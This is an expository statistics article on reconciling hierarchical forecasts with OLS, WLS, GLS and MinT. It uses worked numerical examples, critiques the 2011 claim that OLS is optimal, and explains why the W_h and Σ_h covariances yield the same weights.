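# OLS and GLS reconciliation of hierarchical forecasts when base forecast errors are correlated

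## What is forecast reconciliation, and where do OLS and GLS come in?

Forecast reconciliation adjusts separate forecasts so that they add up the way the data do. Suppose a firm sells in two regions. One model forecasts total sales of 110 units for next month, a second forecasts 60 for the first region, and a third forecasts 40 for the other. The regional forecasts add up to only 100, so a factory that plans production from the total forecast will make ten units more than the regional warehouses expect. Past sales never show such a gap, as the textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* points out, but forecasts for different levels typically do.

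Reconciliation replaces the three forecasts with three that add up. Many sets of numbers do, including (100, 60, 40) and (110, 66, 44), and the choice between them depends on how much we should trust each forecast. Ordinary least squares (OLS) divides the gap among the forecasts using fixed weights, which depend only on which series sum to which. Generalised least squares (GLS) calculates its weights from the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, which describes how large each forecast's errors tend to be and how strongly they move together.

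Forecasts can fail to add up even when each one is made well. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean, and conditional means based on the same information add up whenever the series do. But forecasts of different series often use different information. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) give an example in *Hierarchical forecasting* where a hidden common factor drives two series and hence their total. Each of the three series is forecast from its own past alone, with exactly the right parameters. The forecasts still don't add up, because the weight on older observations shrinks by a factor of 0.24 per period in the forecast of the total and by 0.33 in the forecasts of the parts.

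### Notation

A hierarchy is a set of time series in which some are sums of others. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Australian employment, which divides into major occupational groups such as professionals, and so on down to 340 unit groups such as primary teachers. Sums can also cross, as when a company splits its sales both by region and by product. Many authors call these grouped series, but the algebra is the same.

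Let m be the number of series in all and n the number at the bottom level. The vector y holds all m values at one date, aggregates first, and b holds the n bottom-level values. The summing matrix S, with m rows and n columns, turns the second into the first: y = Sb. The constraint matrix U, with m rows and m−n columns, expresses the same sums as differences that must equal zero. For the firm, m = 3 and n = 2, and the matrices are

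```
       1   1               1
S  =   1   0        U  =  −1
       0   1              −1
```

The first row of S adds the two regions, and each of the other two rows copies one region. Multiplying gives U'S = 0 (the prime marks a transpose), so U'y = 0 for any data y that add up.

The base forecasts, ŷ, are the forecasts of all m series before reconciliation. For the firm, ŷ = (110, 60, 40)', so the incoherence is U'ŷ = 110 − 60 − 40 = 10. Forecasts are coherent when U'ŷ = 0. The coherent vectors form the coherent subspace, which is the n-dimensional space spanned by the columns of S. For the firm, this is a plane in three dimensions.

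Hyndman and colleagues observed that the existing methods all had one form,

ỹ = SGŷ,

where ỹ stands for the reconciled forecasts. The weighting matrix G (P in their paper) has n rows and m columns. It combines the base forecasts into n bottom-level forecasts, and S then adds these up. The result is coherent whatever G is, so choosing a method means choosing G.

### Bottom-up and top-down

Two old methods use very little of ŷ. Bottom-up forecasting keeps the bottom-level forecasts and sums them; top-down forecasting keeps the forecast of the total and splits it in fixed proportions. With proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, the two choices of G are

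```
               0   1   0                   0.6   0   0
bottom-up:     0   0   1      top-down:    0.4   0   0
```

Bottom-up gives (100, 60, 40) and discards the forecast of 110 for the total. Top-down gives (110, 66, 44) and discards both regional forecasts. In a hierarchy of 112 series with 77 at the bottom, bottom-up would discard 35 forecasts and top-down would discard 111.

The proportions usually come from historical data, either as the average of a part's past shares of the total or as the part's past average divided by the total's. OTexts' *Single level approaches* explains that bottom-level data keep all the detail but can be noisy and hard to model, while the total is easier to forecast but hides the seasonal patterns and special events of individual series. Middle-out forecasting is a compromise that starts with forecasts at an intermediate level, then sums them for the levels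 above and splits them for the levels below.

Forecasters argued for decades over whether the top-down or bottom-up method was better. According to Hyndman and colleagues, Grunfeld and Griliches held in 1960 that errors in disaggregated data favour the top-down method, while Orcutt and co-authors replied in 1968 that aggregation loses too much information. In later theoretical work, Tiao and Guttman, and also Kohn, found that the answer depends on the covariance structure of the component series. This suggested that no method with the same G for every hierarchy would always be best.

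### The condition GS = I

A reconciliation method should not change forecasts that already add up, such as 100 for the total and 70 and 30 for its two regions. Bottom-up returns these forecasts unchanged, but top-down with proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 changes the regional forecasts to 60 and 40.

The condition GS = I, where I is the n-by-n identity matrix, rules this out. Any coherent vector has the form Sb, and SG(Sb) = S(GS)b, which is Sb again if GS = I. An equivalent condition is SGS = S. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) gives a third version, that SG is a projection onto the column space of S. It maps every vector of forecasts into the coherent subspace and leaves those already there unchanged. *Forecast reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) showed that many popular methods are projections of this kind.

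The condition SGS = S also ensures that unbiased base forecasts stay unbiased after reconciliation, meaning that their errors still average zero. Let β be the vector of true conditional means at the bottom level. Unbiased base forecasts have mean Sβ, so the reconciled forecasts have mean SGSβ, which equals Sβ when SGS = S. The condition is necessary only if unbiasedness has to hold for every possible β, so top-down forecasts can be unbiased even though they break it. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which two parts always have the same conditional mean, so halving an unbiased forecast of the total gives an unbiased forecast of each part. Hyndman and colleagues wrongly concluded from the broken condition that top-down forecasting can never give unbiased forecasts, and OTexts repeats the claim.

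### Ordinary, weighted and generalised least squares

The least squares methods come from regression, where the data follow z = Xβ + ε and the coefficients β are unknown. OLS weights every observation equally and estimates β by minimizing the sum of squared residuals, which gives (X'X)⁻¹X'z. It is the best linear unbiased estimator if the errors ε are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.

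When they differ, the statistician needs their covariance matrix V, a square table with one row and one column per error. For errors that average zero, the diagonal holds the variances, which are the average squared errors. Each entry off the diagonal is a covariance, the average product of two errors, which is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. GLS, which Alexander Aitken described in 1935, uses the whole matrix to compute the estimate (X'V⁻¹X)⁻¹X'V⁻¹z. Weighted least squares (WLS) is the special case in which V is diagonal, meaning the errors are uncorrelated.

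OLS, WLS and GLS can weight the readings of three thermometers in the same bath differently. OLS gives each reading a weight of 1/3. If the errors are independent but the third thermometer has four times the error variance of the others, WLS gives weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. If all three are equally precise but the first two come from the same batch and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, GLS gives weights of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, because two readings that share part of their error contain less information than two independent ones. The WLS and GLS weights assume that the error covariance matrix V is known. When V is estimated from few observations, GLS can do worse than OLS.

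Reconciliation fits the same mould. The base forecasts take the place of the data, S takes the place of X, and the unknown bottom-level means are the coefficients; this is the regression from which Hyndman and colleagues derived their method. OLS reconciliation uses

G = (S'S)⁻¹S',

and GLS reconciliation uses

G = (S'W_h⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W_h⁻¹,

where W_h, the base error covariance, is the covariance matrix of the errors y − ŷ of forecasts made h steps ahead. This form of GLS is the minimum trace method, or MinT, of Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. The earlier GLS formula had another matrix in that place: Σ_h, the coherency error covariance, which describes how the base forecasts scatter around the true conditional means Sβ. WLS reconciliation uses a diagonal W_h. All of these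 satisfy GS = I whatever positive definite matrix goes in, so a poor choice of covariance costs accuracy but does not introduce bias.

For the firm, OLS gives about (106.7, 63.3, 43.3). Nguyen and colleagues explain each figure as a weighted average of a direct forecast, with weight 2/3, and an indirect one, with weight 1/3. For the total, the direct forecast is 110 and the indirect one is 60 + 40 = 100. For the first region, they are 60 and 110 − 40 = 70. OLS moves each of the three forecasts by a third of the gap between its direct and indirect values, and it would do so even if the model for the total were far more reliable than the other two.

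### Why errors in a hierarchy are correlated

Common shocks are one cause of correlated base forecast errors. In the example of Nguyen and colleagues, each part equals 1 plus 0.8 times a common factor, plus its own noise. A forecaster who knew today's factor exactly still could not predict tomorrow's shock to it, which enters both parts. The two one-step errors would have variances of 1.64 and a covariance of 0.64, giving a correlation of about 0.39. In tourism, travellers often visit several places in one region on a single trip, so a bad season is likely to affect several series together.

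The other cause is simply that the total contains its parts. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) illustrates reconciliation with an invented error covariance matrix for two parts and their total:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Part 2 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Total | 5.8 | 10.8 | 16.6 |

Every entry for the total is a sum of entries for the parts, so 5.8 = 4.0 + 1.8 and 16.6 = 5.8 + 10.8. The parts have a correlation of only 0.3 with each other, but their correlations with the total are 0.71 and 0.88. Setting the covariance of 1.8 to zero would reduce the correlations with the total only to 0.55 and 0.83. A diagonal covariance matrix is therefore hard to defend as an exact description of a hierarchy, though it may still be a useful approximation.

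Real base errors do not add up as they do in this table, because a separate model forecasts the total. The total's error differs from the sum of the regional errors by exactly the incoherence. If the firm sells 62 and 43, for a total of 105, the errors are −5 for the total and 2 and 3 for the regions. The difference is −10, and it would be −10 for any other sales figures, since actual sales always add up. The forecaster therefore knows this difference before the month begins, and GLS uses it with the covariance matrix to estimate how far off each forecast is likely to be.

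### An older problem of the same kind

Economists first faced this problem in national accounts, where separate estimates of income, output and spending disagree. Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade published a paper on the precision of such estimates in 1942, and Byron recast the balancing of accounts as a constrained optimisation problem in 1978. *Insights into regression-based cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) credits the 1942 paper with the projection formula that reconciliation still uses. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) quotes a 1969 passage in which Bates and Granger, the founders of forecast combination, noted the similarity to their own work but remarked that Stone's group had only improved estimates of past income. Nguyen and colleagues note that forecasters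 have an important advantage over national accountants because they eventually learn the true value of what they forecast, such as next month's sales, while the true value of a component of national income never becomes known.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (y − ŷ)² over many forecasts of a series at a given horizon. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the series. The total MSE is the sum of the MSEs over all m series. For unbiased forecasts, it equals the trace of the error covariance matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and MinT minimises this trace.

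Comparisons between methods mostly use the relative change in MSE:

100 × (MSE after reconciliation − MSE of base forecasts) / MSE of base forecasts.

Negative values mean an improvement, although Nguyen and colleagues confusingly call the measure "percentage relative improvement in average loss". In the common-factor example, OLS lowers the total MSE from 8.600 to 8.583, a change of −0.2%. Percentages based on the RMSE look smaller because a 10% fall in MSE is only about a 5% fall in RMSE.

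Error totals and averages over a whole hierarchy can also mislead, because large series have large errors. Nguyen and colleagues use ARIMA models, a standard class of time series models, to forecast monthly visitor nights in Australia in a hierarchy of 112 series. One month ahead, the base forecasts of the national series have an MSE about 245 times the average for a bottom-level region. That single series accounts for about 45% of the total MSE, so a method can look good overall by forecasting it well, even if it barely improves the regional forecasts.

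## Why was OLS called optimal without using any covariance?

OLS reconciliation got its early reputation from a theorem by Hyndman and colleagues, who circulated a first version of their paper in 2007 and published the final one in 2011. They proved that if forecast errors add up in the same way as the data, the GLS formula reduces to the OLS formula and the error covariance drops out. The theorem is correct, but its assumption holds exactly only when the base forecasts already add up and so don't need reconciling.

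### The regression model

Hyndman and colleagues start by writing the base forecasts as

ŷ = Sβ + ε,

where β holds the unknown conditional means of the bottom-level series h steps ahead, and ε has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ_h. Suppose the firm with two regions has true expected sales of 62 and 45. Then Sβ = (107, 62, 45)', and the base forecasts of 110, 60 and 40 have ε = (3, −2, −5)'. These are distances from the expected sales, not from next month's actual sales, which will differ from their expected values by chance.

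If Σ_h were known, GLS would give the unbiased linear estimate of β with the smallest variance. Its weighting matrix is

G = (S'Σ_h†S)⁻¹S'Σ_h†.

The dagger marks the Moore–Penrose inverse, which is used in place of the ordinary inverse when a matrix is singular. A covariance matrix is singular when one error is an exact linear combination of others, and in a hierarchy the error for the total may be very close to the sum of the errors for its parts. Any matrix A with ΣAΣ = Σ is a generalised inverse of Σ. A singular matrix has infinitely many generalised inverses, and the Moore–Penrose inverse is the only one for which AΣA = A and both AΣ and ΣA are symmetric.

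Σ_h is unknown and hard to estimate. For 112 series it has 6,328 distinct entries, and forecasters cannot compute past values of ε because they never observe β, even after the forecast period has passed. Hyndman and colleagues thought a good estimate might be impossible in a hierarchy with thousands of series, so they looked for a method that didn't need one.

### The theorem and its proof

Their solution was to assume that the errors add up as the data do:

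ε ≈ Sε_bottom,

where ε_bottom holds the n errors at the bottom level. If Ω is the covariance matrix of those n errors, it follows that Σ_h ≈ SΩS'. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledged that this is not exact, since bottom-level forecasts do not necessarily sum to the forecasts above them, but they expected it to be approximately true for "any reasonable set of base forecasts".

The invented covariance table in *Automobile demand forecasting* has exactly this form and is therefore singular.

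The theorem takes Σ_h = SΩS' as exact. The proof treats this matrix as the product of SΩ and S' and applies a standard formula for the Moore–Penrose inverse of such a product. When Ω is invertible, the result simplifies in four lines:

```
Σ†      =  S(S'S)⁻¹ Ω⁻¹ (S'S)⁻¹S'
S'Σ†    =  Ω⁻¹ (S'S)⁻¹S'
S'Σ†S   =  Ω⁻¹
G       =  Ω Ω⁻¹ (S'S)⁻¹S'  =  (S'S)⁻¹S'
```

In the last line, Ω cancels and leaves the OLS weights. Hyndman and colleagues then used a 2006 result by Tian and Wiens to show that no other linear unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. This is the basis for their abstract's claim that the combined forecasts have minimum variance "under some simple assumptions".

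They drew two conclusions that they found surprising. The reconciled point forecasts do not depend on the correlations between the series, and the weights depend only on the structure of the hierarchy, not on the data. They admitted that the first may seem counter-intuitive but called it a natural consequence of assuming that errors aggregate in the same way as the data. They also recommended the method for routine use in business and industry, citing a simulation in which it performed best and an application to Australian tourism in which its results were more mixed.

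### The weights for a total and its parts

In a hierarchy with only a total and n parts, the OLS weights follow a simple pattern. With three parts, the matrix that turns base forecasts into reconciled ones is

```
               3    1    1    1
SG  =  1/4 ×   1    3   −1   −1
               1   −1    3   −1
               1   −1   −1    3
```

with the total in the first row and column. For n parts, n replaces each 3 and 1/(n+1) replaces 1/4. Each series gives its own forecast a weight of n/(n+1). The total adds 1/(n+1) of every part's forecast, while a part adds 1/(n+1) of the total's forecast and subtracts the same share of each other part's.

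We can get the same result by dividing the incoherence by n+1, subtracting the quotient from the total and adding it to every part. For the firm, we subtract 10/3 from the total and add it to each region, which gives the (106.7, 63.3, 43.3) found earlier.

If the firm had 99 shops instead of two regions, with the same forecasts of 110 for the total and 100 for the sum of the shops, the total would fall by only 0.1 and each shop would gain 0.1, whatever its size. The sum of the shops would rise by 9.9, which is nearly all of the correction. The gain of 0.1 is 2% for a shop with a forecast of 5 units and 20% for one with a forecast of 0.5.

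### If errors add up exactly

Suppose now that the assumption holds exactly, so that ε = Sε_bottom. Then

ŷ = Sβ + Sε_bottom = S(β + ε_bottom),

which is a coherent vector. The incoherence U'ŷ is zero, and every G with GS = I returns the base forecasts unchanged. The firm's forecasts of 110, 60 and 40 could never occur. In the invented table, the variance of the total's error minus the two parts' errors is 16.6 + 4.0 + 9.0 + 2(1.8) − 2(5.8) − 2(10.8) = 0.

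OLS does have minimum variance in this case, but so does every other method with GS = I. The variance of the bottom-level estimates is

GΣ_hG' = (GS)Ω(GS)' = Ω,

whatever G is. Bottom-up forecasting, which ignores the forecast of the total, does just as well as OLS.

The proof arrives at OLS only because it uses the Moore–Penrose inverse. For any G with GS = I, the matrix G'Ω⁻¹G is also a generalised inverse of SΩS', and substituting it for Σ_h† in the GLS formula gives back the same G. Starting from the bottom-up G, we would "prove" that GLS reduces to bottom-up. The covariance matrix SΩS' contains no information that favours one of these methods over another, so the result depends on which generalised inverse we choose.

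Van Erven and Cugliari (2015) made the central objection in *Game-Theoretically Optimal Reconciliation of Contemporaneous Hierarchical Time Series Forecasts*, calling the motivation for OLS "insufficient". They argued that any version of GLS would give the same answer if the forecasts were coherent, but the choice clearly mattered in their experiments. In one simulation with two regions and their total, bottom-up raised the total squared error by 95% over the unreconciled forecasts, while OLS lowered it by 30%.

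### If errors add up approximately

Hyndman and colleagues claimed only that the assumption was approximately true. That is not enough to make OLS approximately optimal, because the best weights can be far from the OLS weights however good the approximation is.

To see why, add a small independent mistake to some of the firm's forecasts, which would otherwise add up exactly. The part of the errors that adds up cancels out of the incoherence, so the gap of 10 consists entirely of these mistakes. The best way to divide it depends on which forecasts contain them:

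| Forecasts with a small independent mistake | Best total | Best first region | Best second region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Both regions, equal variances | 110 | 65 | 45 |
| All three, equal variances | 106.7 | 63.3 | 43.3 |

OLS is right only in the last row. In the first row, the regional forecasts contain no mistake of their own, so the forecaster should discard the forecast of the total. The answers stay the same if the mistakes become a thousand times smaller relative to the errors that add up, even though Σ_h then gets closer to SΩS'. Knowing that Σ_h is close to SΩS' is therefore not enough to choose the weights.

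The approximation does imply that the choice of method matters less. Smaller mistakes usually mean smaller gaps, and any method with GS = I changes the forecasts little when the gap is small. This is a weak defence of OLS, because it also applies to bottom-up and because forecasters care most about reconciliation when the gaps are large.

The gaps may also grow with the forecast horizon, for instance when separate models project slightly different trends. *Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (2016) warns that the assumption may become less adequate at longer horizons, though OLS would still make the forecasts add up.

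### How the claim changed

Two of the original authors later described OLS more cautiously. In *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015) wrote that it is optimal only under special conditions, such as when the errors ε are uncorrelated with equal variances, or when the base forecast errors add up as the data do. They thought neither was likely to be true. In slides for the talk *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues put OLS under the heading of "approximately optimal" forecasts, next to two weighted methods.

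The two conditions are easy to confuse because both lead to the same formula. Wickramasuriya describes the 2011 paper as assuming Σ_h = kI, with k a positive constant, whereas its theorem assumes Σ_h = SΩS'. With Σ_h = kI, the base forecasts really are incoherent, and OLS is the unique best linear unbiased method, as in any regression with uncorrelated errors of equal variance. This justifies OLS, but the condition is demanding because the forecast of national sales would have to vary around its true mean no more than the forecast for a single shop does.

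Wickramasuriya suggests that Σ_h = kI may be realistic when the base forecasts stay close to the true means. That seems too generous, because good forecasts make all the entries of Σ_h small but don't make the variances equal or the correlations zero.

### What remains in favour of OLS

Apart from the theorem, OLS has the practical advantage of needing no history of forecast errors, so it can be used when a manager supplies some of the forecasts from judgement and nobody has kept a record of past ones. One of the weighted methods, which Athanasopoulos and Hyndman's group call structural scaling, also needs no error history. It assumes that the error variance of each series is proportional to the number of bottom-level series it contains. For the firm, the total would have twice the error variance of a region and would absorb half the gap, giving (105, 62.5, 42.5).

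OLS also changes the base forecasts least in Euclidean distance, meaning it minimises the sum of squared adjustments. For the firm, this sum is 33.3 with OLS, compared with 52 for the top-down forecasts of (110, 66, 44) and 100 for bottom-up. Van Erven and Cugliari prefer to justify OLS this way, as the right method for a forecaster who weights squared errors equally across all series. Their argument requires no assumption about the error distribution. Its weakness is the equal weighting, because a ten-unit adjustment counts the same for a country as for a small town.

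Finally, a forecaster can calculate the weights once and apply them to each new set of forecasts until the hierarchy changes. In 2011 even that calculation could be difficult, because computing (S'S)⁻¹ for a large hierarchy takes a lot of computation. Hyndman and colleagues recommended storing only the non-zero entries of S. In their example of 40 series with 27 at the bottom, only 108 of the 1,080 entries in S are non-zero. For large hierarchies in which every series at a level has the same number of parts, they derived formulas that require no matrix inversion and resemble those of analysis of variance. For large irregular hierarchies, they suggested an iterative method that gives an approximate solution.

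### Prediction intervals

Even under the theorem's assumptions, only the point forecasts can be calculated without the covariance. A prediction interval, the range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, still requires it. Suppose the invented table describes errors measured against actual sales. The total's error variance is then 16.6, and if the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval extends 8.0 units on either side of the forecast. A forecaster who ignored the covariance of 1.8 between the parts would calculate a variance of 13.0 and extend the interval only 7.1 units on either side, so it would fail to contain the actual value more than 5% of the time. Hyndman and colleagues recognised that intervals depend crucially on the correlations, but they left estimating the covariance matrix to a later paper.

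## Which covariance matrix does GLS need?

The GLS formula of Hyndman and colleagues uses Σ_h, the covariance matrix of the base forecasts around the true conditional means. MinT instead uses W_h, the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors against actual outcomes. Forecasters can estimate W_h from past errors, but they have no comparable way to estimate Σ_h. Wickramasuriya proved in 2021 that the two matrices give the same weights.

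### Two kinds of error

Suppose again that the firm's true expected sales are 62 and 45, and that its actual sales turn out to be 62 and 43.

| | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 | Covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast, ŷ | 110 | 60 | 40 | |
| True mean, Sβ | 107 | 62 | 45 | |
| Actual sales, y | 105 | 62 | 43 | |
| Coherency error, ŷ − Sβ | 3 | −2 | −5 | Σ_h |
| Base error, y − ŷ | −5 | 2 | 3 | W_h |
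| Shock, y − Sβ | −2 | 0 | −2 | SΩ_hS' |

The base error is the shock minus the coherency error. The shock is the part of sales that nobody could have predicted from past data. Shocks add up across the hierarchy because actual sales and true means both do, so the shock's covariance matrix has the form SΩ_hS'. Here Ω_h is the covariance matrix of the two regional shocks, whereas in the 2011 theorem it is the covariance matrix of the regional coherency errors.

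At the end of the month, the firm learns its base errors but still not its coherency errors.

### Why regression residuals do not reveal Σ_h

Statisticians usually estimate an error covariance matrix from regression residuals. In reconciliation, the residuals are the differences ŷ − ỹ between the base and reconciled forecasts. With OLS, the firm's residuals are (3.3, −3.3, −3.3). The coherency errors of (3, −2, −5) produce these residuals, but so would (10, 0, 0) or any other coherency errors that leave a gap of 10. Each month's residuals are a third of that month's incoherence times (1, −1, −1). Residuals from any number of months can therefore be used to estimate only the variance of the incoherence, which isn't enough to determine the six distinct entries of Σ_h.

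For any hierarchy, the OLS residuals equal Mε, where

M = I − S(S'S)⁻¹S',

and their covariance matrix is MΣ_hM. M projects every vector onto a space of m−n dimensions, so this matrix has rank at most m−n. In the hierarchy of 112 series with 77 at the bottom, the rank is at most 35, and the residuals supply at most 630 independent numbers about the 6,328 entries of Σ_h. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2015), in *Forecasting hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, concluded that Σ_h is impossible to estimate in practice, and the 2019 MinT paper repeats the claim.

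*Covariance Identification from Regression Residuals* (Chen, 2026) proves that, in a regression on X, adding XB' + BX' to the error covariance leaves the residual covariance unchanged for every matrix B of the right size. More data cannot help, because the information is lost in the projection. Even knowing MΣ_hM exactly would not be enough to work out Σ_h.

Assumptions about Σ_h can make it possible to estimate, but they have to be strong. If Σ_h = kI, one number is enough to estimate k. If the firm assumes only that its three coherency errors are uncorrelated, it still has to estimate three variances from one number.

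Chen also shows that products of residuals and fitted values contain some of the missing information. To use them in reconciliation, a forecaster would have to assume that coherency errors are unrelated to the true means. This assumption is doubtful, since a model that adjusts slowly to a boom will forecast too low when expected sales are high.

### Deriving MinT

MinT avoids the problem by using the errors that forecasters observe. *Optimal forecasts for hierarchical and grouped time series* (Wickramasuriya, 2017), the doctoral thesis that developed the method, describes the MinT solution as similar to the 2011 formula except that the covariance matrix can be estimated.

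The derivation starts from the error of the reconciled forecasts. If GS = I, then y = Sb = SGSb = SGy, and so

y − ỹ = SGy − SGŷ = SG(y − ŷ).

The reconciled errors therefore have the covariance matrix SGW_hG'S', and MinT chooses the G that minimises its trace subject to GS = I. The solution is

G = (S'W_h⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W_h⁻¹.

Ando and Narita (2022), in the IMF working paper *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, found the original proof indirect. That proof minimises a lower bound on the trace, tr(GW_hG'), which is the sum of the error variances at the bottom level only. Minimising a lower bound does not always minimise the original quantity, so the proof still has to show that both problems have the same solution.

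They do have the same solution, but Ando and Narita reach it more directly. They introduce a matrix Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint GS = I and set the derivative with respect to G to zero. Writing W for W_h, this gives the first line below:

```
2WG'S'S  =  SΛ'
G'S'S    =  ½ W⁻¹SΛ'
S'S      =  ½ (S'W⁻¹S)Λ'
G'S'S    =  W⁻¹S(S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'S
G'       =  W⁻¹S(S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹
```

The third line comes from multiplying the second by S' and using S'G' = I. Solving the third line for Λ' and substituting into the second gives the fourth, and S'S then cancels. The transpose of the last line is the MinT formula. Since the trace is a convex quadratic function of G and the constraint is linear, the solution is a minimum.

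To see the formula at work, suppose the firm's base errors have this covariance matrix, with the total first:

```
         22.6    5.8   10.8
W_h  =    5.8    7.0    1.8
         10.8    1.8   10.0
```

MinT changes the base forecasts from (110, 60, 40) to (104, 63, 41) and reduces the sum of the three error variances from 39.6 to 35.0. Bottom-up would have reduced it to 37.6 and OLS to 36.3.

The same G is still best if a firm cares more about its total than about its regions and gives the total's error variance extra weight. Any other G that satisfies the constraint equals the MinT solution plus some matrix D with DS = 0, and it increases the reconciled error covariance by SDW_hD'S'. The diagonal entries of this increase cannot be negative, so no other G gives any series a lower error variance. Ando and Narita interpret this as the absence of any trade-off between variables. They state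 the result for every symmetric, invertible matrix of weights, which is slightly too broad, because with negative weights larger errors can lower the objective and the problem can have no minimum.

The derivation also assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 2019 version of this assumption is strong. It requires the errors to average zero given all past data, so nothing in the history of any series can help predict them. Separate models rarely meet this requirement, since last month's sales in one region may well help predict next month's in the other.

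The formula doesn't depend on this assumption. The equation y − ỹ = SG(y − ŷ) holds for any base forecasts, and if W_h contains the average products of their errors, the same G minimises the total MSE among all matrices with GS = I. The restriction GS = I is harder to defend, because a forecaster who dropped it might also be able to correct the predictable part of the errors.

### A form that inverts a smaller matrix

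The MinT solution can also take the form

G = J − JW_hU(U'W_hU)⁻¹U',

where J = [0 | I] picks out the bottom-level forecasts. J is the weighting matrix of bottom-up forecasting, so MinT amounts to bottom-up plus a correction that depends on the incoherence. For all m series together, the formula becomes

ỹ = ŷ − W_hU(U'W_hU)⁻¹U'ŷ.

In the firm's case, U'W_hU is a single number, the variance of the incoherence:

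22.6 + 7.0 + 10.0 − 2(5.8) − 2(10.8) + 2(1.8) = 10.

The entries of W_hU = (6, −3, −1)' are the covariances between each forecast's error and the amount by which the total's error exceeds the sum of the regional errors. Dividing them by 10 gives each forecast's share of the correction. MinT therefore subtracts 60% of the gap from the total and adds 30% of it to the first region and 10% to the second, which again gives (104, 63, 41).

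Both expressions for G satisfy GS = I and GW_hU = 0. Only one matrix can satisfy both equations, so the two expressions are equal. The second equation means that the reconciled errors are uncorrelated with the incoherence. If they were correlated, the forecaster could use the incoherence to predict the reconciled errors and improve the forecasts further.

*Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) describes the same solution as a minimisation problem. Among all forecasts that add up, the solution ỹ minimises (ŷ − ỹ)'W_h⁻¹(ŷ − ỹ), a sum of squared adjustments weighted by the inverse of the error covariance. With W_h = I, this is the ordinary sum of squares that OLS minimises.

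The form with U is also easier to compute when most of the series are at the bottom level. For the hierarchy of 112 series, it requires inverting one matrix with 35 rows, while the original formula requires inverting W_h, which has 112 rows, and a second matrix with 77. According to Wickramasuriya, simulations for the 2017 thesis showed that OLS or WLS could reconcile nearly 5.5 million series in less than ten minutes. A full covariance matrix for that many series would have about 15 trillion distinct entries, so even storing it would be a problem.

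### Why Σ_h and W_h give the same weights

The 2019 paper treated GLS with Σ_h and MinT with W_h as two different approaches. Wickramasuriya later proved that they are equivalent. The proof begins by splitting the base error into the shock and the coherency error:

y − ŷ = (y − Sβ) − (ŷ − Sβ).

Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging gives

W_h = SΩ_hS' + Σ_h.

The cross terms vanish because the base forecasts use only past data. Given those data, the coherency error is fixed and the shock has mean zero.

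Next, multiply by U. Since S'U = 0, the shock term disappears:

W_hU = SΩ_hS'U + Σ_hU = Σ_hU.

When G is written in terms of U, it depends on the covariance matrix only through this product, so replacing W_h with Σ_h does not change G. The argument requires Σ_h to be invertible. If Σ_h is singular, the 2011 formula with the Moore–Penrose inverse can give different weights or fail.

The firm's matrix is an example of this decomposition:

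```
22.6    5.8   10.8       16.6    5.8   10.8       6   0   0
 5.8    7.0    1.8   =    5.8    4.0    1.8   +   0   3   0
10.8    1.8   10.0       10.8    1.8    9.0       0   0   1
```

The matrix after the equals sign is the earlier invented covariance table, which now describes the shocks. The last matrix is Σ_h, in which the coherency errors are uncorrelated and have variances 6, 3 and 1. MinT divides the gap in proportion to these variances. The shocks contribute most of the error variance, but they do not affect the weights because reconciliation cannot reduce them.

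This largely removes the identifiability problem. Nobody can recover all of Σ_h from past data, but GLS needs only Σ_hU, which equals W_hU, and forecasters can estimate that from past base errors. The same point explains what went wrong with the 2011 theorem, which assumed that Σ_h had the form SΩS', because a matrix of that form has no influence on the weights.

*Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (Møller, Nystrup and colleagues, 2024) describes W_h as a proxy for the unidentifiable Σ_h. For calculating weights, "proxy" is an understatement, because W_h gives exactly the same weights as Σ_h. W_h would be a poor estimate of Σ_h itself, though, because it puts the variance of the firm's forecast of the total around its true mean at 22.6 instead of 6.

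The equivalence holds for full matrices but not for their diagonals. Wickramasuriya describes a WLS method that Hyndman, Lee and Wang proposed in 2016, which assumes that Σ_h is diagonal. Its variances are hard to estimate, so they recommended using the variances of past one-step errors, which estimate the diagonal of W_h. The firm's Σ_h is diagonal, and the correct forecasts are (104, 63, 41), but using the diagonal of W_h gives (104.3, 61.8, 42.5). The second region's forecast is now adjusted more than the first's, although it is closer to the true mean on average. This happens because the second region's sales are more volatile, and the diagonal of W_h combines that volatility with the forecast's error about the mean.

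### The covariance each method assumes

The common methods all use the MinT formula, but with different matrices in place of W_h. In the table, k is a positive constant that cancels out of G, and Ŵ₁ is the sample covariance matrix of past one-step base errors.

| Method | Matrix used for W_h | Entries to estimate for 112 series |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | kI | none |
| WLS by structure | k times a diagonal matrix that counts the bottom-level series in each series | none |
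| WLS by variance | k times the diagonal of Ŵ₁ | 112 |
| MinT(Sample) | kŴ₁ | 6,328 |
| MinT(Shrink) | k times a weighted average of Ŵ₁ and its diagonal | 6,328, plus the weight |

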